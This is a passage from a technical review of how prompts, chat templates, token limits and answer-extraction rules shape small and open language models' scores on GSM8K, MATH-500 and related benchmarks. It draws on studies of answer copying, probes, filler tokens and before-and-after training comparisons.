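| Weak | 4% | 0.50 | 0.4 | 2.5% | −1.5 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| Middling | 10% | 0.90 | 1.0 | 65.6% | +55.6 | 6.6 | +2.8 |
| Strong | 90% | 0.99 | 1.0 | 96.1% | +6.1 | 1.1 | +1.0 |

On all three scales, the middling model gains most from writing out its working. It does single steps reliably but can't do four in one pass, as is true of most of the recent small models on GSM8K. A model's place in the table also depends on the benchmark. PaLM 540B behaved like the strong model on one-step problems and like the middling one on MultiArith.

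### Copying the final answer

After working through the steps, the model still has to write its final answer. Liu studied this stage in Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 2 2B, using GSM8K questions that each model had solved with CoT. Liu placed a ready-made solution at the start of the model's reply, added the four hash signs that come before a GSM8K answer, and let the model fill in the number. Changing the solution showed which parts the answer depended on.

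| Solution placed in the reply | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 100% | 99.6% | 60.4% |
| Wrong intermediate numbers, right answer | 100% | 99.1% | 58.0% |
| All numbers wrong | 7.9% | 11.7% | 3.7% |
| Right intermediate numbers, wrong answer | 7.6% | 8.4% | 1.0% |
| Cut off before the answer | 39.9% | 18.3% | 5.8% |
| No solution | 10.6% | 1.9% | 1.4% |

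Wrong intermediate numbers made almost no difference as long as the right answer appeared in the solution, but correct steps did not help when the solution ended in a wrong answer. In those cases, Qwen and Llama gave the planted wrong answer more than 90% of the time, and Gemma did so 57% of the time. Gemma often failed even with an unaltered solution, apparently because the inserted text was incompatible with its chat template, so its scores are harder to interpret.

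The models could sometimes have calculated the answer instead of copying a number. When the solution was cut off before the answer, Qwen scored 40%. It got 45% right when one operation on the numbers in the last remaining sentence would give the answer, and 23% otherwise. When there was a wrong number to copy, it rarely did even that one operation.

Liu also left the full solution in place and added a wrong number after it. When the number came in a sentence such as "Therefore, the answer is 18", Qwen and Llama copied it between 87% and 95% of the time. Qwen copied a bare number 45% of the time and one introduced by "Note:" 21% of the time, compared with 26% and 34% for Llama. Copying therefore depends on wording that presents the number as an answer, as well as on the number's position. Shuffling all the sentences in the solution lowered accuracy, but keeping the answer sentence at the end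 recovered 99% of the loss for Qwen and 93% for Llama, so the order of the other steps had little effect.

The models in these experiments received solutions that someone else had already calculated, so the results don't show that the models make no use of their own working. A model that writes its own solution has to work out the final number before it can copy it, and these models rarely find that number without writing steps. Liu makes no claim about what happens while a model writes.

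Liu checked the models' own solutions to 500 questions. The final answer matched the last number in the working 96% to 97% of the time, and wrong answers matched it at least 90% of the time. Liu treats the matches in wrong answers as strong evidence of copying. But a model that calculates its answer in the last step and then repeats it would produce the same matches, whether or not the calculation was correct.

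The same check gives a good estimate of e. The final answer was right more than 99% of the time when the last number in the working was right, and at most 3% of the time when it wasn't. So e is close to 1 for these three models, and nearly all their errors come from the steps. If a typical GSM8K problem took four steps, their CoT scores would imply a p of about 0.90 for Qwen and Gemma and 0.82 for Llama. The small models of 2022 were different, since many of their responses had no usable answer.

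Larger models copied more selectively. Qwen2.5-7B copied a planted wrong number 9.5% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B did so between 4.5% and 32% of the time, depending on the number. Wrong intermediate numbers also lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 20 points even though the right answer was there, compared with half a point for the 1B model. Only two models of this size were tested, so the difference may not be due to size. Training on long reasoning seems to help less, since a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output still copied the wrong number 71% of the time.

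### Inside a single step

In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) studied Gemma 2 2B as it added pairs of three-digit numbers. They trained small classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal activity at the equals sign, and the probes predicted the first digit of the sum.

In the last few layers, the best probes predicted with about 92% accuracy which digit the model was about to write. Other probes predicted the correct digit with over 90% accuracy, even though the team had chosen sums so that the model got half of them wrong. The model therefore often wrote a wrong digit while carrying information about the right one.

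Sun and colleagues tested whether the probes might have been doing the addition themselves, using the two numbers in the question. At layer 5, probes could already read most digits of both numbers with at least 95% accuracy, but probes for the sum worked well only in much later layers. The team cautiously suggests that the model holds partial, noisy information about the result, which the probes learn to clean up.

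Gemma was given addition-only GSM8K problems and wrote each step as an equation. Probes trained only on plain sums could also tell right steps from wrong ones in this written working about 85% of the time. Gemma apparently represents 327 + 471 in much the same way whether it appears alone or halfway through a word problem, which is an assumption of the step-error model.

Sun and colleagues then used a probe to trigger corrections. It flagged 200 of 685 steps, of which 178 were wrong. After each flagged step, the team added a short remark that the step looked suspicious and had the model redo it. This fixed 11.8% of the wrong steps and spoiled none of the right ones. Small repairs can add up over several steps. A model with p = 0.8 that could fix 11.8% of all its errors would raise its four-step score from 41% to 46%.

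Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, looked for the parts of a model that CoT relies on. They ran Qwen2.5-0.5B on 32 SVAMP problems with one example in the prompt, which included working in one run and not in the other. They then copied the output of selected attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) from the run with working into the run without it.

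Copying activity from the CoT run into the direct run one attention head at a time did very little, but copying a group of heads together moved the direct run's predictions clearly towards those of the CoT run. The effect was weaker when the copied activity came from a different problem, and random activity had no such effect. Part of the same-problem effect may come from copying the answer itself, because the activity could be taken from anywhere in the working, including places where the model had already written the answer.

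The team also switched the selected heads off:

| Heads switched off | Bare equation | Direct | CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4% | 31.3% | 65.6% |
| Selected by patching | 9.4% | 12.5% | 0.0% |
| Chosen at random | 34.4% | 15.6% | 37.5% |

The selected heads clearly matter for CoT, but they aren't specific to written reasoning because they also matter for bare equations. Without them, the model also omitted the closing phrase and confused the exemplar with the question, so Dura and colleagues describe the heads as general support for reasoning. With 32 problems, the difference between 12.5% and 15.6% in the direct column is a single question.

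The top row doesn't fit the step-error model. Most SVAMP problems need one operation, so a language model that gets only 34% of the bare equations right shouldn't reach 66% by writing out the same operations in a solution. The most likely reason is that the bare equations came with no exemplar, and the model often continued them with something other than an answer.

### Extra tokens without content

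Filler tests replace the written working with meaningless text. In an early test in 2022, a row of dots did not help LaMDA 137B, but later tests have had more varied results.

Pfau and colleagues showed that a four-layer transformer with 34 million parameters, trained from scratch on a puzzle called 3SUM, can learn to use a row of dots before its answer. The input is a list of short digit strings, and the task is to determine whether any three of them add up to a multiple of 10 in every position. With 12 strings, the model scored 66%, close to guessing, when it had to answer at once, and 100% when the dots came first.

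The model learned to use the dots only when its training data also included written solutions made of separate sums that it could do in any order. Training on solutions in which each step depended on the one before did not help it use the dots. This matches the theory that dots give a transformer more places to calculate in parallel but don't add layers before the answer. Most word problems require steps in order, as when the model has to calculate the 72 rolls before it can subtract the 42.

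More recent models can use filler without any special training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, told models to answer at once but put a count such as "1 2 3 ..." between the question and the answer. On 907 fairly easy competition problems, counting to 300 raised Claude Opus 4.5 from 45% to 51%. Opus 4.5 is a large model, and weaker ones gained much less. These are the scores on 600 generated expressions with five to seven operations each:

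| Model | No filler | Counting to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28.3% | 35.0% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 5.5% | 6.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.2% | 15.0% |

Only the first two changes are larger than chance would easily produce. Factors other than ability also matter. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest starting score of all the models, at 53.2%. Its score fell to 31.8% with filler but rose to 68.3% when Greenblatt repeated the problem ten times instead.

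*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found even larger gains in open models, though again in very large ones. Filler raised the score of DeepSeek V3, which has 671 billion parameters, from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations. The intermediate values were readable from the model's activity over the filler. They appeared in the same order through the layers as in an ordinary direct answer, but were spread over more positions. The model seemed to be doing its usual single pass more reliably, rather than working step by step as it would in writing. Filler did not help every very large model, since Qwen 3 480B gained nothing on addition.

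Filler also seems not to help models that can solve almost none of the problems directly. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Qwen3.5-397B solved 0.9% of a set of multi-step arithmetic problems directly, and no kind of filler changed that. Many small models have similarly low direct accuracy on GSM8K.

Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, concluded that small models benefit most from filler, such as blank spaces, placed before the answer. SmolLM2-1.7B gained the most, up to 12 points on multiple-choice questions. On ARC-Challenge, a school science test, adding 64 blank spaces before the word "Answer:" raised its score from 42.7% to 53.0%. But with the same kind of filler, Gemma 3 4B's score barely changed on that test and fell 2 to 3 points on MMLU, so the benefit doesn't simply grow as models shrink.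 The researchers scored these tests by checking which option letter the model gave the highest probability. A weak model may tend to pick certain letters, and filler could raise its score by changing that tendency without any extra reasoning.

Their GSM8K results are inconclusive for arithmetic because the prompts contained the benchmark's worked solutions. The models mostly had to find the answer in the text, which is the stage Liu studied.

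Prasad and colleagues' training experiment comes closer to a clean test. Training Gemma 3 4B to write a filler sentence before the answer barely raised its GSM8K score, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

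## Seven open models under one protocol

In the step-error model, e is the share of answers that the scoring program can read. A length limit or a strict extraction rule lowers e much more for some models than for others, so a comparison under a fixed protocol partly measures how well each model suits the protocol. Manik and Wang (2026) give an unusually detailed example in *Gemma 4, Phi-4, and Qwen3*, which tests seven open models on the same questions under three prompts. They later expanded and revised the study for a journal as *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*. The scores below come from the journal version unless the first version is mentioned.

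### Scores under three prompts

Four of the seven models have 8 billion parameters or fewer. Two of the larger ones, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, are mixture-of-experts models, which use only 3 to 4 billion parameters per token. Microsoft trained the two Phi models to reason at length before they answer.

Each model answered 238 GSM8K questions with greedy decoding and a limit of 512 tokens. The study used 238 questions because another of its benchmarks, an easier part of MATH, has only that many. The scoring program looked for the answer on a final line after four hash signs.

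| Model | Parameters | Zero-shot | CoT | Few-shot CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 5 billion | 69.3% | 68.5% | 71.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 8 billion | 79.0% | 79.0% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 26 billion | 79.4% | 78.2% | 68.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 79.0% | 79.0% | 81.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30 billion | 78.2% | 75.6% | 80.7% |
| Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning | 3.8 billion | 18.1% | 21.0% | 31.5% |
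| Phi-4-Reasoning | 14 billion | 4.2% | 0.8% | 2.1% |

Gemma-4-26B-A4B has the highest zero-shot score, level with Qwen3-8B and 10 points above Gemma-4-E2B. With exemplars it drops to fifth place, 14 points below Qwen3-8B and 3 points below Gemma-4-E2B, which has about a fifth as many parameters. Exemplars raise the scores of Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E2B but lower that of Gemma-4-26B-A4B, so the contrast appears on all three scales for measuring a gain.

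### Which differences are larger than chance

With 238 questions, the published 95% intervals for scores of 70% to 80% are 10 to 12 points wide. Manik and Wang also ran GSM8K with 500 questions. They drew both samples with the same random seed, so many questions probably appear in both, and the larger test is not an independent repeat. It does narrow the margins. This table gives the change from zero-shot to few-shot CoT in points, with the unpaired 95% margin:

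| Model | 238 questions | 500 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | +1.7 ± 8.2 | +4.4 ± 5.7 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | −3.8 ± 7.5 | −3.4 ± 5.3 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | **−11.3 ± 7.8** | **−9.6 ± 5.5** |
| Qwen3-8B | +2.9 ± 7.1 | +4.2 ± 5.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | +2.5 ± 7.3 | +1.0 ± 5.3 |
| Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning | **+13.4 ± 7.7** | **+16.6 ± 5.1** |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | −2.1 ± 3.1 | −1.4 ± 1.9 |

Only the loss for Gemma-4-26B-A4B and the gain for Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning are larger than their margins. Paired margins would probably be narrower, and one or two more changes might then exceed them.

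The results support only half of the reversal between the two Gemma models. Without exemplars, the larger model leads by 10.1 points, which exceeds the margin of 7.8. (The two published intervals overlap slightly, but that doesn't rule out a real difference.) With exemplars, the smaller model leads by 2.9 points, well within the margin of 8.3. The same holds in the larger sample, where the larger model leads by 10.6 points without exemplars (margin 5.5) and the smaller model leads by 3.4 with them (margin 5.7). Gemma-4-E2B may therefore not be the better model even with exemplars.

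There is stronger evidence that exemplars changed the gap between them. The gap changed by 13.0 points (margin 11.4) in the smaller sample and 14.0 points (margin 7.9) in the larger one. So the size of the larger model's advantage depends on the prompt, even if the order of the two models doesn't. In the zero-shot results, only 1.3 points separate first from fourth, which is too small a difference to rank the top four models.

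### All three prompts asked for working

The "zero-shot" column is not a direct-answer baseline, because its GSM8K prompt also included an instruction to reason. The zero-shot prompt was the question followed by "Answer:", and the CoT prompt replaced that word with "Let's think step by step." The software then added the same rules to every GSM8K prompt. The first was "Reason in no more than 4 short steps", and the others required the hash-sign line and nothing after it.

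Response times suggest that the models wrote out their working under both prompts. Manik and Wang recorded token counts but published only the times. Gemma-4-E4B took 4.9 seconds per question with the zero-shot prompt and 5.1 with the CoT prompt, and Qwen3-8B took 6.7 and 6.9. Gemma-4-E4B was much faster on ARC-Challenge, a school science test where the models were told to return only a letter, taking 0.15 seconds with the zero-shot prompt.

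The labels had the opposite problem on ARC, where the CoT prompt asked the model to think step by step and then forbade any explanation. Comparing "zero-shot" with "CoT" therefore means comparing two kinds of written working on GSM8K and, for a model that obeyed the rules, two kinds of direct answer on ARC.

The study therefore can't show how much written working helps these models. The first two columns of scores mainly show the effect of adding "Let's think step by step" when a model has already been told to reason. For the Gemma and Qwen models, that effect ranges from zero to a loss of 2.6 points, all within the margins. The four-step rule might also have lowered every score a little, because a model that followed it would have to combine steps on the longer problems.

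Comparing the last two columns isolates the effect of exemplars reasonably well, because both prompts include the rules and the step-by-step phrase. The three exemplars were single-operation problems. In one, a store sells 12 notebooks on Monday and 15 on Tuesday, and the working is 12 + 15 = 27. Gemma-4-26B-A4B scored 10 points lower with the exemplars than without them.

Gemma-4-26B-A4B took 11.6 seconds per question with the CoT prompt and 14.3 with exemplars, so its responses probably got longer. Short exemplars can lower a model's accuracy by shortening its working, but that doesn't fit the longer times here. More responses may have reached the length limit before the answer. The model might also have answered correctly and then continued with invented questions in the same format, so that the scoring program picked up a wrong number. The published scores can't distinguish these possibilities.

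### Why Phi-4-Reasoning scored almost zero

Phi-4-Reasoning has 14 billion parameters and specialist training in reasoning, but it scored between 0.8% and 4.2%. Manik and Wang checked how often the program found no answer at all in its responses:

| Phi-4-Reasoning on GSM8K | Zero-shot | CoT | Few-shot CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No readable answer | 95.8% | 98.3% | 97.5% |
| Readable answers | 10 | 4 | 6 |
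| Of these, correct | 10 | 2 | 5 |

The counts in the last two rows were calculated from the published percentages. Across the three prompts, 17 of the 20 readable answers (85%) were correct. The model probably finished early on the easiest questions, so this is not an estimate of its general accuracy. But the strict score mostly measured whether the model finished in the required format.

Results from a more lenient parser support this. Manik and Wang wrote the parser for diagnosis only. It searched for likely answers in responses that the strict rule couldn't parse, and it raised the score to between about 45% and 51%. They attribute the failures to missing final answers, formatting problems and long reasoning traces, and warn against treating the strict scores as a clean estimate of the model's mathematical ability.

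The length limit was almost certainly involved. Phi-4-Reasoning took up to 4.9 seconds per question on TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test about common misconceptions, where the limit was 256 tokens. On GSM8K, where the limit was 512 tokens, the model took 9.7 to 9.8 seconds, almost exactly twice as long, so nearly all its responses must have run to the limit on both tests.

Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning's times also doubled, from about 4.1 seconds to between 8.2 and 8.4, so most of its responses probably reached the limit too. Exemplars raised its score from 21.0% to 31.5%, probably by getting it to write an answer after hash signs somewhere within the 512 tokens. They didn't make it stop sooner, since its responses were not noticeably faster.

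### How many tokens reasoning models need

A limit of 512 tokens is very short for these models. In *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) tested 53 models on 14 basic tasks, such as adding, multiplying or sorting lists of whole numbers. Their software generated new problems for each test, so the models could not have memorised the answers.

| Model | Accuracy | Average tokens |
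|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (14 billion) | 78.9% | 379 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 72.2% | 6,066 |
| Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning | 70.2% | 3,172 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.1% | 3,028 |

Phi-4-Reasoning wrote 16 times as many tokens as Phi-4 and got fewer problems right. On one division problem, Phi-4 used 47 tokens, while Phi-4-Reasoning used 1,456 and checked its answer three times. The team read about 5,000 responses by hand and found that most long ones contained repeated checks, contradictions or irrelevant exploration. About 11% contained extra steps that helped.

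The team then repeated the test with a limit of 1,024 tokens. Phi-4-Reasoning's accuracy fell from 72.2% to 53.5%, and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus's fell from 69.5% to 44.3%. Accuracy remained relatively stable for models without this kind of training, because their responses were usually short enough to fit within the limit.

From tests with different reasoning budgets, Srivastava and colleagues also proposed a curve for accuracy at a budget of b tokens:

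A(b) = A_max × (1 − e^(−b/τ)) + ε(b)

Here A_max is the highest accuracy the model reaches, e is the base of natural logarithms (not the share of readable answers), τ is about 1,000 tokens, and ε(b) is the error that builds up in long responses. If ε is ignored, a model should keep 64% of its best accuracy at 1,024 tokens and 40% at 512. Phi-4-Reasoning kept 74% at 1,024, so the curve somewhat underestimates that model, and the tasks were not word problems. Still, a loss of roughly half at 512 tokens would be unsurprising, while the limit alone would probably not cause a fall to 2%.

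The extraction rule accounts for much of the rest. When a response had no box, the overthinking study could look for an answer in several other ways, so a model could get credit for a response that was cut off. Manik and Wang's strict rule gave no credit for such responses. The two causes can't be separated completely, because the required line comes at the end of a response. With a higher limit, the strict rule would probably have found many more answers.

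Asking for short reasoning doesn't solve the problem either. In the overthinking study, prompts that asked for concise answers cut Phi-4-Reasoning's output by 63%, but it still averaged more than 2,200 tokens, over four times Manik and Wang's limit. The instruction to use no more than four short steps evidently had little effect on this model.

It is less clear how much Manik and Wang's token limit affected the Qwen models. The test collection *BeyondBench* (2025) includes similar easy arithmetic, on which Qwen3-30B-A3B used an average of 2,415 tokens. Under Manik and Wang's limit, however, this model and Qwen3-8B scored between 76% and 82%, so they must usually have finished much sooner. The limit may still have lowered Qwen3-8B's score. In tests by Jo and colleagues, with a limit of 4,096 tokens, it scored about 89% to 92% under the extraction rules that suited it. Those tests also used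 a different prompt and decoding, so the limit may explain only part of the gap.

Google's Gemma 4 models also have a thinking mode, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). The two smaller Gemma models took only about 5 seconds per question, which suggests it was off. If so, the comparison was between Gemma models that answered briefly enough to meet the limit and Phi models that could not. NVIDIA's *Evaluation of Reasoning Models*, a guide to its testing software, recommends separate settings for reasoning models because their responses are longer and more likely to get stuck in loops.

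### The first version had different winners

Manik and Wang's first version used the same seven models and 100 questions from each benchmark. Its GSM8K results are very different:

| Model | First version, zero-shot | First version, few-shot CoT | Final version, zero-shot | Final version, few-shot CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E4B | 40% | 67% | 79.0% | 75.2% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 31% | 68% | 79.4% | 68.1% |
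| Qwen3-8B | 1% | 28% | 79.0% | 81.9% |
| Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning | 1% | 8% | 18.1% | 31.5% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 66% | 11% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Phi-4-Reasoning had the best zero-shot score in the first version and the worst in the final one. Worked examples raised Gemma-4-E4B's score by 27 points in the first version and seemed to lower it slightly in the final one. The choice of questions can't explain differences this large.

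At least three parts of the protocol seem to have changed between the first version and the final one. Phi-4-Reasoning took about 4.8 seconds per question in the first version, half as long as in the final one, so the original token limit was probably near 256. The first version describes an instruction to end with the hash-sign line but doesn't mention a limit on the number of steps. Its scoring program could fall back on common answer phrases and then on the last plausible number in the response.

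Together, these changes explain the Gemma results fairly well. In the first version, Gemma-4-E4B took 8.7 seconds per question without exemplars and 6.1 with them. Exemplars probably helped by making its responses short enough to finish. In the final version it took 4.9 seconds without exemplars, despite the higher limit, presumably because the new rule called for a few short steps. Exemplars were then no longer necessary to keep its responses short, and their benefit disappeared.

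Phi-4-Reasoning's 66% probably came from the last-number rule. If the model had worked out the answer before its response was cut off, the last number in the text was often the right one. Manik and Wang originally suggested that the score dropped to 11% with examples in the prompt because the examples interfered with the model's own style of reasoning. But the model may instead have still been discussing the examples or the instructions when it ran out of tokens.

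That explanation doesn't work for Qwen3-8B, which scored 1% under the same fallback rule. Its rise to 79% must come from some combination of the new limit, prompt and scoring, but the two versions differ in too many ways to tell which mattered most.

The first version concluded that few-shot CoT was the best strategy for six of the seven models, averaged across four benchmarks. In the final version's GSM8K results, exemplars clearly helped only Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning.

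### Choosing between strict and lenient scoring

The extraction rule can change a ranking even when the prompt and the token limit stay the same. Jo and colleagues tested five reasoning models on GSM8K. These are the scores for four of them, including DeepSeek's distilled version of Llama 3.1 8B and its Qwen3 counterpart:

| Way of finding the answer | Qwen3-8B | R1-Llama-8B | R1-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
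|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard strict rule | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.3% |
| Standard flexible rule | 19.3% | 69.2% | 85.1% | 33.3% |
| Format requested in the prompt | 88.6% | 54.8% | 85.8% | 93.5% |
| Rule covering many answer phrases | 91.9% | 63.1% | 83.4% | 89.6% |
| Second prompt asking for the answer | 91.1% | 76.0% | 91.1% | 95.0% |

Qwen3-8B trails R1-Qwen3-8B by 66 points under the standard flexible rule but leads it by 8.5 points under the rule that covers many phrases. Under the latter rule, Qwen3-8B also scores higher than Qwen3-32B, which has four times as many parameters and outscores it in all the other rows.

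Jo and colleagues recommend the second prompt, which works much like the closing phrase Kojima and colleagues used in 2022. On MMLU, it also recovered answers from many responses that had hit the limit, and its scores put the three Qwen3 models in order of size, which scores from the best extraction rules had not done.

The method is more consistent but still makes errors. On GSM8K, the team examined responses for which the second prompt and the conventional rule gave different answers. The second prompt was right in 16.3% of these cases and the rule in 6.1%, so both were usually wrong. The method may also give a model too much credit when a response breaks off, because the model may solve the last step while answering the second prompt.

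Scores for DeepSeek's distilled models also vary for many other reasons. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports that subtle differences in test conditions changed these models' scores substantially, which made the improvements claimed for later versions hard to reproduce.

A lenient rule for extracting answers can make a score much too high. In Manik and Wang's original TruthfulQA test, the correct option was A for every selected question. Phi-4-Reasoning scored between 99.6% and 100%, although nearly all its responses seem to have reached the 256-token limit. The original program had probably counted a stray capital A in the unfinished text as the answer. When Manik and Wang shuffled the options and reran the test, the model scored between 0.8% and 9.7%, and about 90% to 98% of its responses had no readable answer. On ARC-Challenge, where the position of the correct answer varies, the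 model's original scores were between 27% and 30%, close to chance.

A score can also be misleading when the program finds an answer in every response. On the easier part of MATH, the program extracted an answer from all of Phi-4-Reasoning's responses, but only 1% to 4% were correct. A cut-off response may contain the final answer, an intermediate result or a number from the question, and a simple rule can't distinguish them.

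### The case for counting unfinished answers as failures

Manik and Wang defend strict scoring as a test of how well a model works in practice. Software that reads the answer from the last line can't use a response that ends mid-calculation, even if the right number appears earlier. They argue that the results show how hard a model can be to deploy behind a standard interface, and that users also need to know its speed and memory use.

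This is a good reason to report strict scores, but a user can usually raise the token limit and wait longer for an answer. Phi-4-Reasoning produced about 53 tokens per second in their tests, so the 6,066 tokens it averaged in the overthinking study would take nearly two minutes. Gemma-4-E4B took about 5 seconds per GSM8K question. Someone choosing between these models would need to know how accurate Phi-4-Reasoning is when allowed to run for two minutes, which can't be inferred from a score measured at 512 tokens.

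## Comparing a model before and after training with the same prompt

Using the same prompt can also distort a comparison between two versions of one model. Researchers usually measure the benefit of training by running the same benchmark with the same prompt before and after. But training changes how a model responds to a prompt as well as which problems it can solve. If the prompt suits only the trained version, the measured gain includes both changes.

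### Three estimates of one training gain

*LightReasoner* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports GSM8K scores for two versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. One is Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a base model that Alibaba trained on a large collection of mathematical text. The other was also instruction-tuned. The chain-of-thought (CoT) prompt was "Please reason step by step, and put your final answer within \boxed{}", together with the problem. The plain prompt contained only "Question:", the problem, and "Answer:".

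| GSM8K score | Plain prompt | CoT prompt | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 42.5% | 38.4% | −4.1 |
| Instruction-tuned | 56.5% | 84.8% | +28.3 |
| Apparent gain from tuning, in points | +14.0 | +46.4 | |

Tuning appears to add 46.4 points with the CoT prompt and 14.0 with the plain one. If each version of the model gets the prompt that suits it better, the gain is 42.3 points, from 42.5 for the untuned model with the plain prompt to 84.8 for the tuned model with the CoT prompt. The three estimates rank in the same order as ratios (2.2, 1.3 and 2.0) and in log-odds (2.2, 0.6 and 2.0), so the disagreement doesn't depend on the scale.

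According to Wang and colleagues, the base model did worse when told to reason because it often repeated fragments of the question and partial solutions until it reached the output limit. For a base model, "Answer:" is probably a more familiar cue than an instruction to put the answer in a box.

The plain prompt has a different fault. It encourages the model to answer before working anything out. In one example, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The base model first answered that the stops were 5 miles apart. It then correctly calculated 45 − 20 = 25, but subtracted 20 again and returned to 5. Wang and colleagues chose their examples from problems the base model got wrong, so the examples don't show how often this happens.

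A better prompt would probably raise the base model's score well above 42.5%. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a general base model of the same size, scored only about 7% on GSM8K in Wang and colleagues' tests, judging by the differences between models they report. Zhao and colleagues measured 68.4% for the same model with eight exemplars in the prompt. The exemplars probably helped mainly by showing the model how to finish a solution. If the mathematical version can also reach 68.4%, tuning adds about 16 points instead of 42.

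The low baseline also affects the gain from the paper's own training method. LightReasoner compares a model's predictions with those of a weaker model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and trains the stronger model on the tokens where the two differ most, without checking whether any answers are right. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 42.5% on GSM8K with the plain prompt before training and 70.6% with the CoT prompt afterward, a gain of 28.1 points. Wang and colleagues had also attached the CoT prompt to every training example.

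With the CoT prompt both before and after training, the gain would have been larger, at 32.2 points, so the choice of prompts did not exaggerate it. But the model may have learned mostly how to respond to that prompt. The same method added only 1.9 points to the instruction-tuned version, which already responded to it well. That version also had less room to improve, so its small gain is not conclusive.

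### The chat template and reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several solutions to each problem, a program gives each one a reward, and training makes the solutions with higher rewards more likely. For mathematics, the program usually extracts the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 if it doesn't. A model can therefore get more reward by solving more problems or by writing more of its answers in a form the program can read.

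In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model that researchers often use for such experiments, before further training. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, it scored 50.6% with its official chat template and 72.2% without it. They point out that the base model had no training on conversations in that format.

During reinforcement learning, the model's score rose towards the level it had already reached without the template. The team concludes that much of the apparent gain came from the model adapting to the template. Removing the template would have raised the starting score by 21.6 points without any training.

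The template has a similar effect on measurements of instruction tuning. These gains, in percentage points, are calculated from the team's MATH-500 scores:

| Model | Base, template | Tuned, template | Gain | Base, no template | Tuned, no template | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.0% | 72.2% | +32.2 | 67.6% | 72.8% | +5.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.6% | 82.2% | +31.6 | 72.2% | 83.6% | +11.4 |
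| Qwen3-4B | 37.6% | 64.2% | +26.6 | 68.0% | 58.4% | −9.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.2% | 63.2% | −4.0 | 70.8% | 62.6% | −8.2 |

Without the template, Qwen2.5-7B's gain shrinks from 32 points to 5, which is within the unpaired margin of 5.7, and Qwen3-4B's gain becomes a loss. The tuned Qwen3 models might have scored higher with a limit above 4,096 tokens, because they tend to reason at length. The template lowered the Qwen3-4B base model's score by 30 points but the 8B base model's by less than 4, so its effect can differ even within one family.

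A very low starting score can make training look far more effective than it was. In one experiment covered by Gupta and Joshi, training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on MATH-500 from 4.8% to 75.9%, a gain of 71 points. Wu and colleagues got 67.6% from the untrained model without the template, and from that starting score the gain would be about 8 points. This is only a rough estimate because the two teams used different setups, but the untrained model could evidently solve far more than 4.8% of the problems.

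### Memorized questions

Wu and colleagues also found that the Qwen2.5 models had probably seen many of the MATH-500 questions in training. They gave each model the first 60% of every question and let it continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the question exactly 54.6% of the time and gave the right answer 53.6% of the time. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a newer benchmark, LiveMathBench, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced none of the questions.

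Memorized questions make a score too high as a measure of reasoning, which is the opposite error from the one an unfamiliar template causes. The 72.2% is therefore the right baseline for measuring how much training raised the MATH-500 score, but it doesn't show how well the model could solve new problems.

The two effects are hard to separate completely. With the template, Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered only 20.2% of the shortened questions correctly, so the template may also have made it harder for the model to recall what it had memorized, which could account for some of the 21.6 points.

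Minerva Math, a benchmark with little sign of memorization, provides a partial check. The template lowered Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on it from 14.7% to 9.2%, a drop barely larger than chance would explain. But it raised the Qwen3-8B base model's score from 11.0% to 20.6%. The template can therefore affect scores without contamination, and it doesn't always lower them for a base model.

### Answers that move into the box

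Even with a suitable prompt, the extraction rule can favor the trained version. Developers often train a model on mathematics and then cite higher scores on general tests as evidence that its new skills transfer. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) measured how much the extraction rule contributes to these gains.

Lyu compared publicly released base models with versions that other teams trained from them by reinforcement learning. Each model answered up to 500 questions per benchmark under two prompts, only one of which asked for the answer in a LaTeX box. Lyu scored each response both with extraction rules copied from public software and with a new rule that extracts a clearly stated answer from the box or the text.

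In one example, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The trained version put B in a box. Both answers are correct, but a scoring rule that accepts only boxed answers marks the base version's wrong.

For each pair of models, the calculation compares two gains:

reported gain = trained score − base score, using the public rule

corrected gain = trained score − base score, using the new rule

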